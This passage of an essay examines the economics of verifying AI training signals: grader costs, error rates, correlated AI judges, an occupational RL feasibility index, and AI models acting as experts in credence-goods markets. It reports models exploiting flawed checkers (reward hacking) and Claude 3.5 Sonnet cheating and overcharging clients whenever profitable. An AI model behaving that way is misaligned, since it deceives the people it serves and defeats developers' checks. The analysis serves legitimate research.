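- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

As evidence, Wei points out that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them so far. But Wei also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few hard-to-check tasks could have appeared among these examples.

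The law leaves out the cost of the five properties. Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make checking trivial, but somebody has to pay for that preparation. The law also largely leaves out coverage. In one of Wei's examples, any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly. That check would not reveal whether the site stores passwords carelessly.

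### Fixed costs and delay

Barber and Denain gathered information for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people who build or use training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise. Creating a task, including its grader, usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. However, one copy may support hundreds of tasks.

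The cost of each verdict therefore depends heavily on how often the developer uses the environment. Suppose a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each, for a total of $600,000. If a model attempts every task 64 times in each of five training runs, the developer gets 96,000 verdicts at $6.25 each. With only one run and sixteen attempts per task, it gets 4,800 verdicts at $125 each. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would cost $100 for a fifteen-minute verdict, and the developer would have nothing to build first.

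Developers cannot reuse a task forever, because a model that always succeeds at it learns nothing more from it. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one would drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Selling the same environment to several developers spreads its cost. Two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

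The attempts cost money too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected that within a year each attempt would use about 500,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). At $15 per million tokens, one attempt would cost $7.50, and 64 attempts in each of five runs would cost $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task that will use this much computing power. Their company builds such tasks, so it benefits if developers agree.

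Slow checks also delay training, even if they cost little. A developer can run many checks at once, but each round of training has to wait for verdicts on the model's latest attempts. Over a thousand rounds, a check that takes one second adds about 17 minutes, while one that takes a day adds almost three years. The results of a diet or an investment take too long to wait for, so the developer would have to use an expert's forecast instead, which is faster but less reliable.

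### The price of a bit

A cheap verdict may also tell the developer very little. One way to compare verdicts is by their cost per bit of information. This measure is only an illustration, not an established way of pricing training data. If a verdict costs *c* and is wrong with probability *e*, the cost per bit is

*c* / (1 − H(*e*)), where H(*e*) = −*e*·log₂*e* − (1 − *e*)·log₂(1 − *e*)

H, the binary entropy, here measures how much doubt the verdict leaves about whether the work was good. It is 0 if the verdict is always right and 1 if the verdict is wrong half the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

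| Error rate | Bits per verdict | Cost per bit of a $100 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | $140 |
| 10% | 0.53 | $190 |
| 20% | 0.28 | $360 |
| 30% | 0.12 | $840 |
| 40% | 0.03 | $3,440 |

A grader who is wrong 5% of the time is therefore worth six times the fee of one who is wrong 30% of the time. Because of this gap, a paid check can cost less per bit of information than a free one. If each attempt costs $7.50 and the check is free but has a 30% error rate, the total cost is $63 per bit. A $5 check with a 5% error rate raises the cost of each checked attempt to $12.50 but lowers the cost per bit to less than $18.

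The formula assumes that half the attempts are good and that good and bad work are equally likely to get the wrong verdict. If only 3% of attempts succeed, even a perfect verdict provides just 0.19 bits on average, because failure is expected. Real checks also tend to make one kind of error more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one set of mathematics problems a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If half the answers were right, the rule-based checker would provide about 0.75 bits per verdict and the language model about 0.2.

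When competent experts disagree, the error rate is hard even to define. A developer can hire one expert and treat their opinion as correct, which makes the verdicts consistent but trains the model to suit one person's taste.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

The formula also treats errors as random, and random errors seem to do surprisingly little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and reversed some of the test results. Reversing all the results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups of attempts lowered the final score by less than a percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty in these figures means the losses could be larger. Reversing results for individual attempts did more harm, lowering the score by three to four points at a rate of 10%.

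Replacing the tests with a small language model as the judge lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.704, although each figure for a model judge comes from a single run.

A model can learn to exploit a checker's errors if they follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct working, and its accuracy improved but stayed below the level reached with accurate checking. When the word was "python", the model learned to write useless code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under accurate checking.

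Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse in this way even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at first. A developer who measures the error rate before training may therefore greatly underestimate how much the errors will harm training.

### Why more graders may not help

A developer can reduce random errors by buying several verdicts and taking the majority. If nine graders are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, so that one grader's mistake does not make another's more likely, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time.

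Now suppose that every grader misjudges the same 20% of answers, perhaps because those answers are long and sound confident. On the rest, each grader makes independent mistakes 12.5% of the time. Each grader is still wrong 30% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong about 20% of the time. Adding more graders would not bring that below 20%, because they would all misjudge the same answers.

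AI judges have this problem to a large degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were related, using questions that a hundred people had already answered. The number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

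The nine-judge panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A panel of equally able but independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, their answer differed from the majority's 9% of the time. Some of these differences may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was only what most people chose.

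Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that a larger panel of ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. Somebody has to supply trustworthy verdicts, but only for those examples.

Shared mistakes also affect comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself.

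### When a cheap check costs more than it saves

A check can be fast, accurate and hard to fool but still cover only part of the work. Leaving the rest unchecked saves the developer money once, during training, but may cost users money every time they use the model. Suppose expert review of code quality would add $1 million to the cost of training. Without that review, the model writes five million fixes that pass their tests but each take a human reviewer an extra minute to tidy up. At $120 an hour, the extra time costs users $10 million.

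The developer may still choose the cheaper training, since it keeps the $1 million and others pay the $10 million. Clients would pay more for the better model if they could see the difference, but they may not if code quality is a credence good for them.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that some developers still reward models for the share of tests passed on a common set of programming problems without checking whether the tests are adequate. The consequences of inadequate tests vary. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training score by about 8 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2. A developer who trusted the training score would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

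### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the economy around the gap between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check. For each task, they compare two costs:

- The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge.
- The cost to verify is *w*·*t*/*S*, where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long the true result takes to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience.

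A delay before the result is known makes checking more expensive even if the inspection is short, because the expert remains responsible until then. An experienced expert can often reduce this cost by foreseeing the result. But if an expert with twice the experience needs half the time and charges three times the rate, checking costs 50% more.

Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. They can afford to check it when verification costs less than the most they are willing to pay for safety. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

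| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the share of all tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose AI can cheaply do half of all tasks, and people can afford to check 60% of tasks, with the same rate for tasks AI can do and tasks it can't. The verifiable share is then 30%, and the other 20% of tasks that AI can do are in the Runaway Risk Zone. If AI becomes able to do every task cheaply, these shares rise to 60% and 40%. AI then does more useful work that people can check, but also more work that nobody checks.

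Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone anyway if others bear most of the losses. One remedy they propose is to hold firms liable, which would give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

They also describe a "Codifier's Curse". Experts who correct an AI system's work leave a record of their judgement, which helps to train a system that depends less on them. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge. But if one expert refuses and another with similar knowledge accepts, the first loses the fee and the record is created anyway. The lawyer who charges $100 for a verdict may thus help to create an automatic grader that costs a few cents.

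This should make training signals cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues argue that automation could also make them more expensive. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating it may leave fewer people able to judge difficult cases later. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't establish which effect is larger.

### Does human time limit checking?

In the model, automation keeps getting cheaper as computing power grows, while human time still limits checking. Formal proof is a counterexample to the second assumption. Once a mathematician has written a statement in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check any proposed proof of it without human help.

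Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are easy to verify. They also classify any check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test, as execution rather than verification. This makes their claim partly true by definition, because a check that a machine can perform no longer counts as human work.

Even formal proof requires some human judgement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

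But a person needs to examine each problem statement only once. If a mathematician spends an hour on it, which costs $150, and a model then attempts 5,000 proofs, the human cost is three cents per attempt. Human time limits how many problems the developer can prepare, but hardly limits how many attempts it can check. With legal opinions, an expert may have to read every new attempt. Rubrics reduce this work, but the grading then ignores whatever they leave out.

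Training can also require less checking than use. A client may want every legal opinion checked, but a developer needs verdicts only on the attempts used for training. A task in the Runaway Risk Zone could therefore still be affordable to train on if the model's skill carries over to new cases.

Using AI to check AI is the other way to save human time. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, and assume that this greatly increases the risk. Kohli's results support the warning, but they do not show how much shared blind spots increase the risk in ordinary work, or whether a checker with different information would make fewer of the same mistakes.

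### Data from ordinary work

Developers may also be able to collect training data without paying anyone to create it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product. The data make machines better at the task, so firms use machines for more of it and collect still more data. Workers in this model also produce data that firms later use to automate their jobs.

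Without links between tasks, whether the tasks with little data get automated depends on how easily other tasks can replace them. If the economy needs every task, people keep doing the ones with little data, and their work gradually produces more data. If tasks are easy to substitute, production can concentrate in those that already have plenty of data, and the others may never be automated.

Data from one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, machines eventually take over almost all of them. This can still take a long time, since machines may quickly automate a closely connected core of tasks but lack useful data for the rest until later. The share of work left to people eventually shrinks according to a power law. If that share fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, reaching 1% would take ten times as long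 as reaching 10%.

For credence goods, the weak point is the assumption that doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. A law firm's archive shows what its lawyers wrote, but often not whether the advice was right or necessary. A model that imitates the archive will learn the firm's mistakes along with its skill. Spillovers may also be weak, as they were in Damani and colleagues' experiment. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks do not transfer very well to other abilities.

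Even when good data exist, a task may be too rare to justify the cost of using them. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and a smaller cost each time it runs. If training costs $100,000 and the system saves $1 per inspection, a factory needs 100,000 inspections to break even. The paper estimates that scale explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's cost advantage over people. It projects that by 2035 computer vision will reach 23% of American firms, which will employ 60% of workers. These figures are quite uncertain because, according to an earlier draft, they rely on a language model's estimates of each task's complexity and tolerance for error.

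A supplier can overcome the problem of scale by serving many small firms. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that selling AI as a service makes more tasks worth automating, because many users share the development cost. Fifty factories with 2,000 inspections each could together pay for the $100,000 system if the same system works in all of them. The development cost is harder to share when expert work depends heavily on local rules or individual clients, because each variation may need its own tasks and its own expert to check them.

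## Which professions can supply cheap training signals?

A program can check most of a payroll clerk's work against known rules but cannot do the same for a therapist's. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimates how much US occupations differ in this respect. Its RL Feasibility Index scores each occupation from 0 to 100 by how feasible it is to train AI on its tasks with reinforcement learning.

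The index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from a US government database. A language model first labels each task by whether it requires a body. Tasks that require one, such as laying floors, score 0, because the index is about training in software and leaves out robots. The model scores every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions and writes a short justification before each score.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score |
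|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the work, so nobody has to consult experts who disagree | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A cheap digital copy of the setting is good enough for practice | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Each case looks much like the last | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The work takes few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
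| Feedback | Verdicts are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The work needs only text, code or a software interface | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The work produces something an outsider can grade | 6.6 |

The averages cover only tasks that pass the test for physical work. If *S* is the average of a task's eight scores, the task's index is (*S* − 1)/9 × 100, so a task with eight scores of 7 gets 67. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' indexes, weighted by importance. In the revised version of the index, data entry keyers score 76, payroll clerks 75 and tax preparers 71. The average occupation scores 29, and 47 occupations score 0.

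### What changed after May

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink released a first version in May 2026. For the revision, they kept the scoring instructions but replaced the scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. This raised payroll clerks' score from 66 to 75. In the May version, nine points separated first place from tenth. The newer model also rated verification as one of the two biggest obstacles to training, which the older model had not done.

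In the revised version, two other models also scored the tasks. All three ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96, though one gave desk work noticeably higher scores. This makes the ranking more believable than any single score, but it could still be wrong, because language models can share mistakes, as Kohli's nine AI judges did.

In the May version, occupations in the upper middle of the wage scale scored highest, and the best and worst paid scored lowest. Scores followed a similar pattern by seniority, averaging 33.6 for entry-level positions, 36.7 for the middle ranks and 26.8 for executives. Among occupations of similar seniority, those with twice the salary scored about 8.5 points higher.

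The revised scores are still highest in the middle ranks, but salary no longer makes a significant difference after controlling for seniority. Pay does help describe the jobs that language models can assist with but are hard to train for, which pay $123,000 on average and in which 44% of workers are managers or executives.

To identify those jobs, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an earlier measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The two correlate at 0.91 across all occupations, but at 0.38 when physical tasks are excluded from both. In May, the figures were 0.88 and 0.15. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the low scores that both measures give to manual work.

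Eloundou and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people rate the tasks, and the figures above use GPT-4's ratings. With the human ratings, the correlation among non-physical tasks is −0.10. The two measures are supposed to capture different things, so a low correlation is not a fault in itself. But it is odd that the index correlates somewhat with GPT-4's ratings and not at all with the human ones, since both answer the same question. GPT-4 may have judged the tasks better than the human raters did, or language models may tend to rate work in similar ways.

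The comparison attracted attention because it seemed to reveal a new group of exposed workers. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026) reported that the next wave of AI might transform a very different segment of the workforce than people had thought, including power plant operators, railroad conductors and aircraft cargo supervisors. The change looks smaller in the revised figures. In a large database of professional profiles, occupations that score above the median on the new index but below it on Eloundou's account for 3.3% of positions, while those above the median on both account for 75%.

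There is little evidence yet on whether the index predicts anything. The May version found that occupations one standard deviation higher on the index had 2.9% fewer job openings after the release of ChatGPT than they would otherwise have had, but the result was marginally significant (*p* = 0.085). The gap seems to have opened only after late 2024. That fits the growing use of reinforcement learning, though employers may also have cut back on these jobs for other reasons.

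### What an average hides

A task that nobody can verify may still get a high score. A task that scores 1 on verification and 9 on everything else averages 8, which gives it an index of 78, higher than that of any occupation. A task that scores 7 on every dimension gets only 67, even though a developer could train a model on it and would have no reliable way to score attempts at the first task.

This conflicts with the paper's own reasoning. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink write that a task that is perfectly verifiable but cannot be simulated is no more suitable for training than one that can be perfectly simulated but not verified. They call simulation a prerequisite, but describe problems such as hidden information and varied cases as surmountable. If training needs both verification and simulation, a task should score no higher than the weaker of the two allows. Under that rule, the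 first task would fall from 78 to 0 and the second would stay at 67.

They defend equal weights as a way to avoid arbitrary choices about which dimensions matter more. The choice of weights may also make little difference to most scores, because a task that scores high on one dimension usually scores high on the others. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation. Some of this consistency could be artificial, since one model gives all eight scores in the same reply and its overall assessment of a task may influence each score.

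Tool access is the exception, because its correlation with verification is only 0.03. Work that consists of reading and writing can therefore earn points for tool access even if no one can tell good writing from bad. Raising the tool access score from 3 to 9 adds eight points to a task's index.

Counsellors score above the median, even though the paper gives psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested professional judgement. This is partly because the median is low. Physical tasks make up 44% of the total and all score 0, so the median occupation scores only about 29, which almost any desk job can exceed. Without the physical tasks, the median is 56. Counsellors' average also includes keeping records and writing reports, which are easier to check than whether a client is getting better.

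The scores are also a poor measure of coverage, the share of the work's value that a check captures. Two tasks can get the same verification score even if the check covers nearly everything that matters in one and only half of it in the other. The paper's example of the easiest verification is code that compiles, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Even full test suites miss a lot, since the maintainers who worked with METR would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed them.

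A list of tasks may leave out part of a job's value before anyone scores the tasks. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that many looked narrowly at tasks. They argue that this focus can overstate AI's effect on an occupation because it ignores how people adapt to change and contribute beyond their assigned tasks.

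The index also does not measure cost, so a developer cannot use it to estimate what a reliable verdict on a task would cost today. A good score for a subjective task may be partly a forecast, because the scoring instructions allow for methods that could plausibly exist within five years, including better AI judges.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, avoid averaging by rating tasks separately for how much thought they demand, what physical abilities they need, and whether laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. For example, drafting a legal brief takes a specialist but is done entirely on a computer, while sorting recycling by hand takes little thought but a lot of dexterity. One of their tests is whether two workers would produce the same output, which is close to contestability. However, a difficult task can still be easy to check, like Wei's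 sudoku.

### Work that managers cannot measure

Organization theorists faced a similar problem long before language models. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a company's parts division in which 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year, while the warehouse that stored and shipped them needed about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. Buyers asked several manufacturers for a price, so their supervisor could check most decisions by comparing the bids. The warehouse had no such comparison, so foremen had to watch people work.

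Ouchi sorted jobs by whether managers can measure the results and whether they know which steps produce them.

| | Managers know which steps work | Managers do not know which steps work |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are measurable** | Moon landing: check either | Fashion boutique: check the results |
| **Results are not measurable** | Tin can factory: check the steps | Research laboratory: choose people carefully |

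Nobody can write down rules for picking next season's dresses, but a shop can count how many of a buyer's choices sold and how far it had to mark down the rest. In a tin can factory, a manager can tell that the cans are good without looking at them, by checking that every machine and worker is following the right steps. In a laboratory, no set of rules leads to a discovery, and its value may take fifty years to become clear. Ouchi thought that laboratories therefore have to rely on recruits whose long training has taught them the right values, which he called "clan" control. Hospitals rely on the training of doctors and nurses in much the same way.

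Ten years later, in the book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified government agencies by whether managers can observe the work and its results. Managers can observe both in production agencies, only the work in procedural agencies, only the results in craft agencies, and neither in coping agencies. (Wilson calls the work "outputs" and the results "outcomes", whereas Ouchi calls the results "outputs".) Researchers have used these categories widely, but according to *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, nobody had systematically measured Wilson's two dimensions at any level of government.

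The two classifications are similar, but Wilson's managers may be unable to see the work, while Ouchi's may see it and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. A head teacher, for example, can sit through a lesson without learning whether it will make the pupils more curious. A developer can record everything a model writes, so Wilson's problem largely disappears in training. Ouchi's problem remains, because a complete transcript of a therapy session with an AI does not show which replies helped.

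Wilson (1993) wrote *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* with police and prisons in mind. He suggested that agencies whose goals are too vague to test should look at how schools, colleges and hospitals define success. Those institutions employ several of the professions whose work is hardest to score.

### Nine professions compared

The table below applies credence goods theory and multitask theory to nine professions. Its entries are rough inferences from the theories and the available evidence, and nobody has measured them. "Procedure visible" means an outsider can see what was done and knows what should have been done. The last column covers whether improving the checked part of the work is likely to harm the rest.

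| Profession | Outcome visible? | Procedure visible? | How late and disputed is the verdict? | Value that cheap checks cover | Do checked and unchecked parts compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Yes | Yes | Days, little dispute | Most | Hardly |
| Tax preparer | Partly | Mostly | Seconds for sums, years for audits; some dispute | Much | Sometimes |
| Programmer | Mostly | Mostly | Seconds for tests, months for upkeep; some dispute | Perhaps half | Sometimes |
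| Power plant operator | Yes | Yes | Seconds in normal running, years for rare faults; little dispute | Much of the routine | Sometimes |
| Radiologist | Partly | Partly | Days to years, some dispute | Some | Often |
| Litigator | Yes, but not its cause | Partly | Months to years, much dispute | Little | Often |
| Teacher | Partly | Partly | Months for tests, decades for the rest; much dispute | Some | Often |
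| Therapist | Barely | Barely | Months to years, much dispute | Very little | Probably |
| Chief executive | Yes, but not its cause | Barely | Years, much dispute | Very little | Often |

**Payroll clerk.** Hours, rates and deductions determine the right payment, so a program can recalculate it. This fits payroll clerks' high scores in both versions of the index. Complaints would be a worse signal than recalculation, because employees have less reason to report an overpayment than an underpayment. The insurance company Kerr describes had a similar problem with complaints about its claims staff.

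**Tax preparer.** Software can catch arithmetic errors and missing forms, which partly explains the index score of 71. It is harder to know whether a disputed deduction would survive an audit or whether another preparer would have found a legal way to pay less. Rewarding a model for low tax bills could teach it to make reckless claims.

Compilers and test suites can check a programmer's work in seconds, but the maintainers in METR's study cared about much that the tests left out. The newer models in that study improved both on the tests and by the maintainers' standards, so the two goals do not always conflict. They would conflict if a model learned to pass tests with code that worked only for the cases tested.

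**Power plant operator.** Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that monitoring and control jobs have verifiable results, a limited set of possible actions and immediate feedback from instruments. However, much of an operator's value may come from handling a fault that occurs once in a career, and a simulator can include only the faults its designers thought of. The closest comparison is Ouchi's example of the moon programme. Everyone could see whether the capsule came back, but failure would have been so serious that hundreds of controllers monitored every step.

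**Radiologist.** The May version of the index listed physicians among the occupations where language models are useful but training is hard. Radiology is probably easier to train on than most branches of medicine, because the scans are already digital and a biopsy can often show whether a suspicious spot is cancer. But doctors don't take biopsies from patients whose scans look clear, so a missed tumour may be discovered years later or never. Rewarding a model only for the tumours it finds would also encourage false alarms. Experts can disagree even about a real finding, as the Swiss dentists did when they saw the same X-ray and chose different teeth to fill.

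**Litigator.** Legal briefs are written on a computer, so a developer can collect as many attempts as it likes, and a program can check whether the cited cases exist. It takes a specialist to judge whether the argument is good, which Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga recognise by classing the work as expert synthesis. The court's decision comes late and depends on the facts, the judge and the other side, so a well-argued case can lose.

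Students' test scores are a cheap and fairly prompt measure of teaching, but rewarding teachers for them can draw effort away from everything else, and sometimes even from teaching the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 trying to improve her performance rating by passing pupils the answers to a statewide test.

Experts disagree about whether therapy has worked, and a client might have recovered without it. Client satisfaction ratings are cheap to collect but could reward a therapist who avoids painful subjects. A developer could pay experts their usual rates to grade transcripts, but the grades would reflect their opinion of the conversation rather than provide evidence that the client improved.

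**Chief executive.** Profits and share prices are public, but they also reflect the economy, competitors and decisions by earlier executives. The index rates chief executives low even though language models can help with much of what they write. Under its scoring instructions, the same task can count differently depending on who does it, so drafting a letter is routine for a legal secretary but high-stakes strategy for a chief executive.

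The table and the index differ mainly in how they rank the professions in the middle. Both put clerks near the top and executives low. Programmers and power plant operators rank higher on the index, which counts whether checks exist, than in the table, which considers how much the checks cover, because their cheap checks miss expensive failures. To train on what those checks miss, a developer would have to pay for maintainers' reviews or simulations of rare accidents, and could no longer count on cheap signals.

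### Splitting jobs by task

The table gives each profession a single position, but tasks within a profession differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. A therapist's appointment notes are easier to check than the appointment itself, and a litigator's citations are easier to check than the strategy they support. AI is therefore likely to take over some tasks in a profession well before others.

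The division of work between models and people might follow the job-design result of Holmstrom and Milgrom, which puts the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another. A trained model would suit the first job, since developers can reward it heavily for checkable results. People would keep the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom were not writing about machines, however, and a firm would also consider whether a model or a person could do each task more cheaply.

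Suppose four tax preparers each spend 30 hours a week on returns and 10 on advice. If a model prepares the returns, one person can give all 40 hours of advice. Unless lower prices bring in more clients or someone has to check the returns, the other three lose their jobs, even though AI has not automated the whole profession. The remaining adviser now does only the work that clients find hardest to judge. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the firm should pay that adviser a fixed or nearly fixed salary, and so has less evidence for deciding whether the advice is worth the money.

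Some jobs need to be broken down further than they are in official task lists. The government database, for example, lists diagnosing and repairing heating systems as a single task. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split it in two, because the diagnosis requires thought but no physical work, while the repair requires manual work in an unpredictable place. The index gives a whole task 0 if it fails the test for physical work, so any diagnosis bundled with a repair could be left out of the score. An AI that made the diagnosis and had no stake in the repair would resemble the separate diagnostician that Darby and Karni proposed in 1973.

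Splitting works best when the checkable part is a separate product, such as a payroll calculation or a set of appointment notes. A program's readability can't be separated from the code that passes the tests, and one worker can't make a legal brief persuasive while another makes it accurate. For work like this, the developer has to find a way to score the unmeasured quality too, or accept that someone will have to fix the result.

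Dividing the work can also waste knowledge. A preparer going through a client's receipts may notice that the client has started a business and needs advice about it. If a model prepares the return, the adviser has to read the file separately or rely on the model to flag the new business. As with diagnosis and repair at a garage, this gives firms a reason to keep some tasks together even when a model could do one of them cheaply.

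Laws and professional rules may also keep tasks together. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40% of American labour time, weighted by its economic importance, goes to tasks AI can already handle without physical equipment and without breaking such rules. For a further 20%, the obstacle is professional standards, regulation or the need for a person to take moral responsibility. A radiologist, for example, may have to sign a report that a model wrote. For the signature to mean anything, the radiologist also has to look at the scan, which takes up part of the time the model saved.

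## What happens when the expert for hire is an AI?

Developers have few easy ways to tell whether a model's legal strategy or therapeutic advice is good, and the people who ask for the advice usually have fewer. An AI that sells such advice is in much the same position as the mechanic or the dentist. Economists have tested how AI models behave in that position by putting them into the market from the worked example, where a cure is worth 10 and the treatments cost 2 and 6.

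*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) compared human experts with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The clients in this comparison were all people recruited online, and they dealt with each expert only once. The AI was told to earn as much as possible for a person who would keep the money. It was also told that real people would bear the consequences.

| Protection | Possible income achieved, human experts | Possible income achieved, AI experts | Clients' share of income, human experts | Clients' share of income, AI experts |
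|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61% | 37% | 70% | 41% |
| Input verifiability | 65% | 39% | 73% | 56% |
| Outcome liability | 84% | 84% | 66% | 38% |

Income here includes the 1.6 that clients earned by staying out of the market.

Most human experts were honest, even though they were anonymous and would never meet the client again. About 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four clients. The AI cheated whenever cheating was profitable. With neither protection, it gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged 5, so its clients gained nothing on average and would have done better to stay away. Only 44% of clients went to the AI, compared with 66% who went to a human expert.

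Outcome liability made the AI market as efficient as the human one, but the AI charged 8, and most of the gain went to its owner. Under all three sets of rules, clients did worse with AI experts than with human ones, while the experts' owners did better. Experts therefore have a reason to use AI even where it makes the market less efficient.

In another version, the AI also received data on 300 human clients' choices and the prices they had seen. It then posted prices of 4 and 8 under input verifiability. These prices have equal markups, which should signal honesty. Clients trusted the AI about as often as they trusted human experts, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment. They gained 1 on average, instead of the 4 they would have gained from honest treatment at the same prices. The AI did not meet the assumption behind Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result that experts do the right thing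 when cheating earns them nothing extra.

### Showing clients the AI's objective

Erlei then let human experts delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. In half of the markets they took part in, they could also choose the AI's objective, and a small majority of those who delegated picked one that took the client's income into account. The most popular of these was to maximize the total income of expert and client.

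With neither protection, 66% of clients entered the market when they could not see the chosen objective, and 80% did when they could. The share choosing a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing one that maximized total income rose from 20% to 58%. The selfish AI's prices were lower (3 and 5, against 4 and 8), which is probably why clients preferred it when they knew nothing else. But they gained 0 on average from using it, while honest treatment from the other AI was worth 4.

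Showing clients the AIs' objectives raised the share of possible income achieved from 52% to 74%. However, experts earned most when every AI was selfish and clients did not know it. An expert who can hide the AI's objective may therefore prefer to do so, and an expert who can lie about it will claim to have chosen a generous objective. In the experiment, clients could trust the objectives they saw because the researcher guaranteed them, but real clients would need an auditor or a regulator to do that. Even a truthful copy of the AI's instructions might not be enough, since training also shapes how a model behaves.

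### Markets with AI on both sides

People may soon send AI agents to buy expert services as well as sell them. Erlei and Meub simulated this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all four experts and all four clients. They instructed the experts to maximize their own income, to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, or to maximize total income, or gave them no objective. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of objective and protection.

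With outcome liability, every client entered the market. Without it, five of the eight combinations attracted no clients at all. The AI clients' choices show how poorly they understood the experts' incentives. Under input verifiability, experts with no stated objective charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The cheap treatment had the larger markup, so clients should have expected to get it whatever their problem, for an average gain of 1. Every client came, although staying out paid 1.6. Selfish experts charged 5 and 9, which gave both treatments the same markup. Honest treatment at those prices would have been worth 3 to a client, but no clients came. These experts would also have cheated, so the clients were right to stay out, but they seem to have done so because of the higher prices.

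Erlei and Meub also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every combination and compared them with the human data from Dulleck and colleagues. The table covers markets where clients could not recognize experts from earlier rounds.

| Experts | Clients who traded, neither protection | Undertreatment, neither protection | Overcharging, neither protection | Clients who traded, input verifiability | Undertreatment, input verifiability |
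|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 79% | 88% | 53% |
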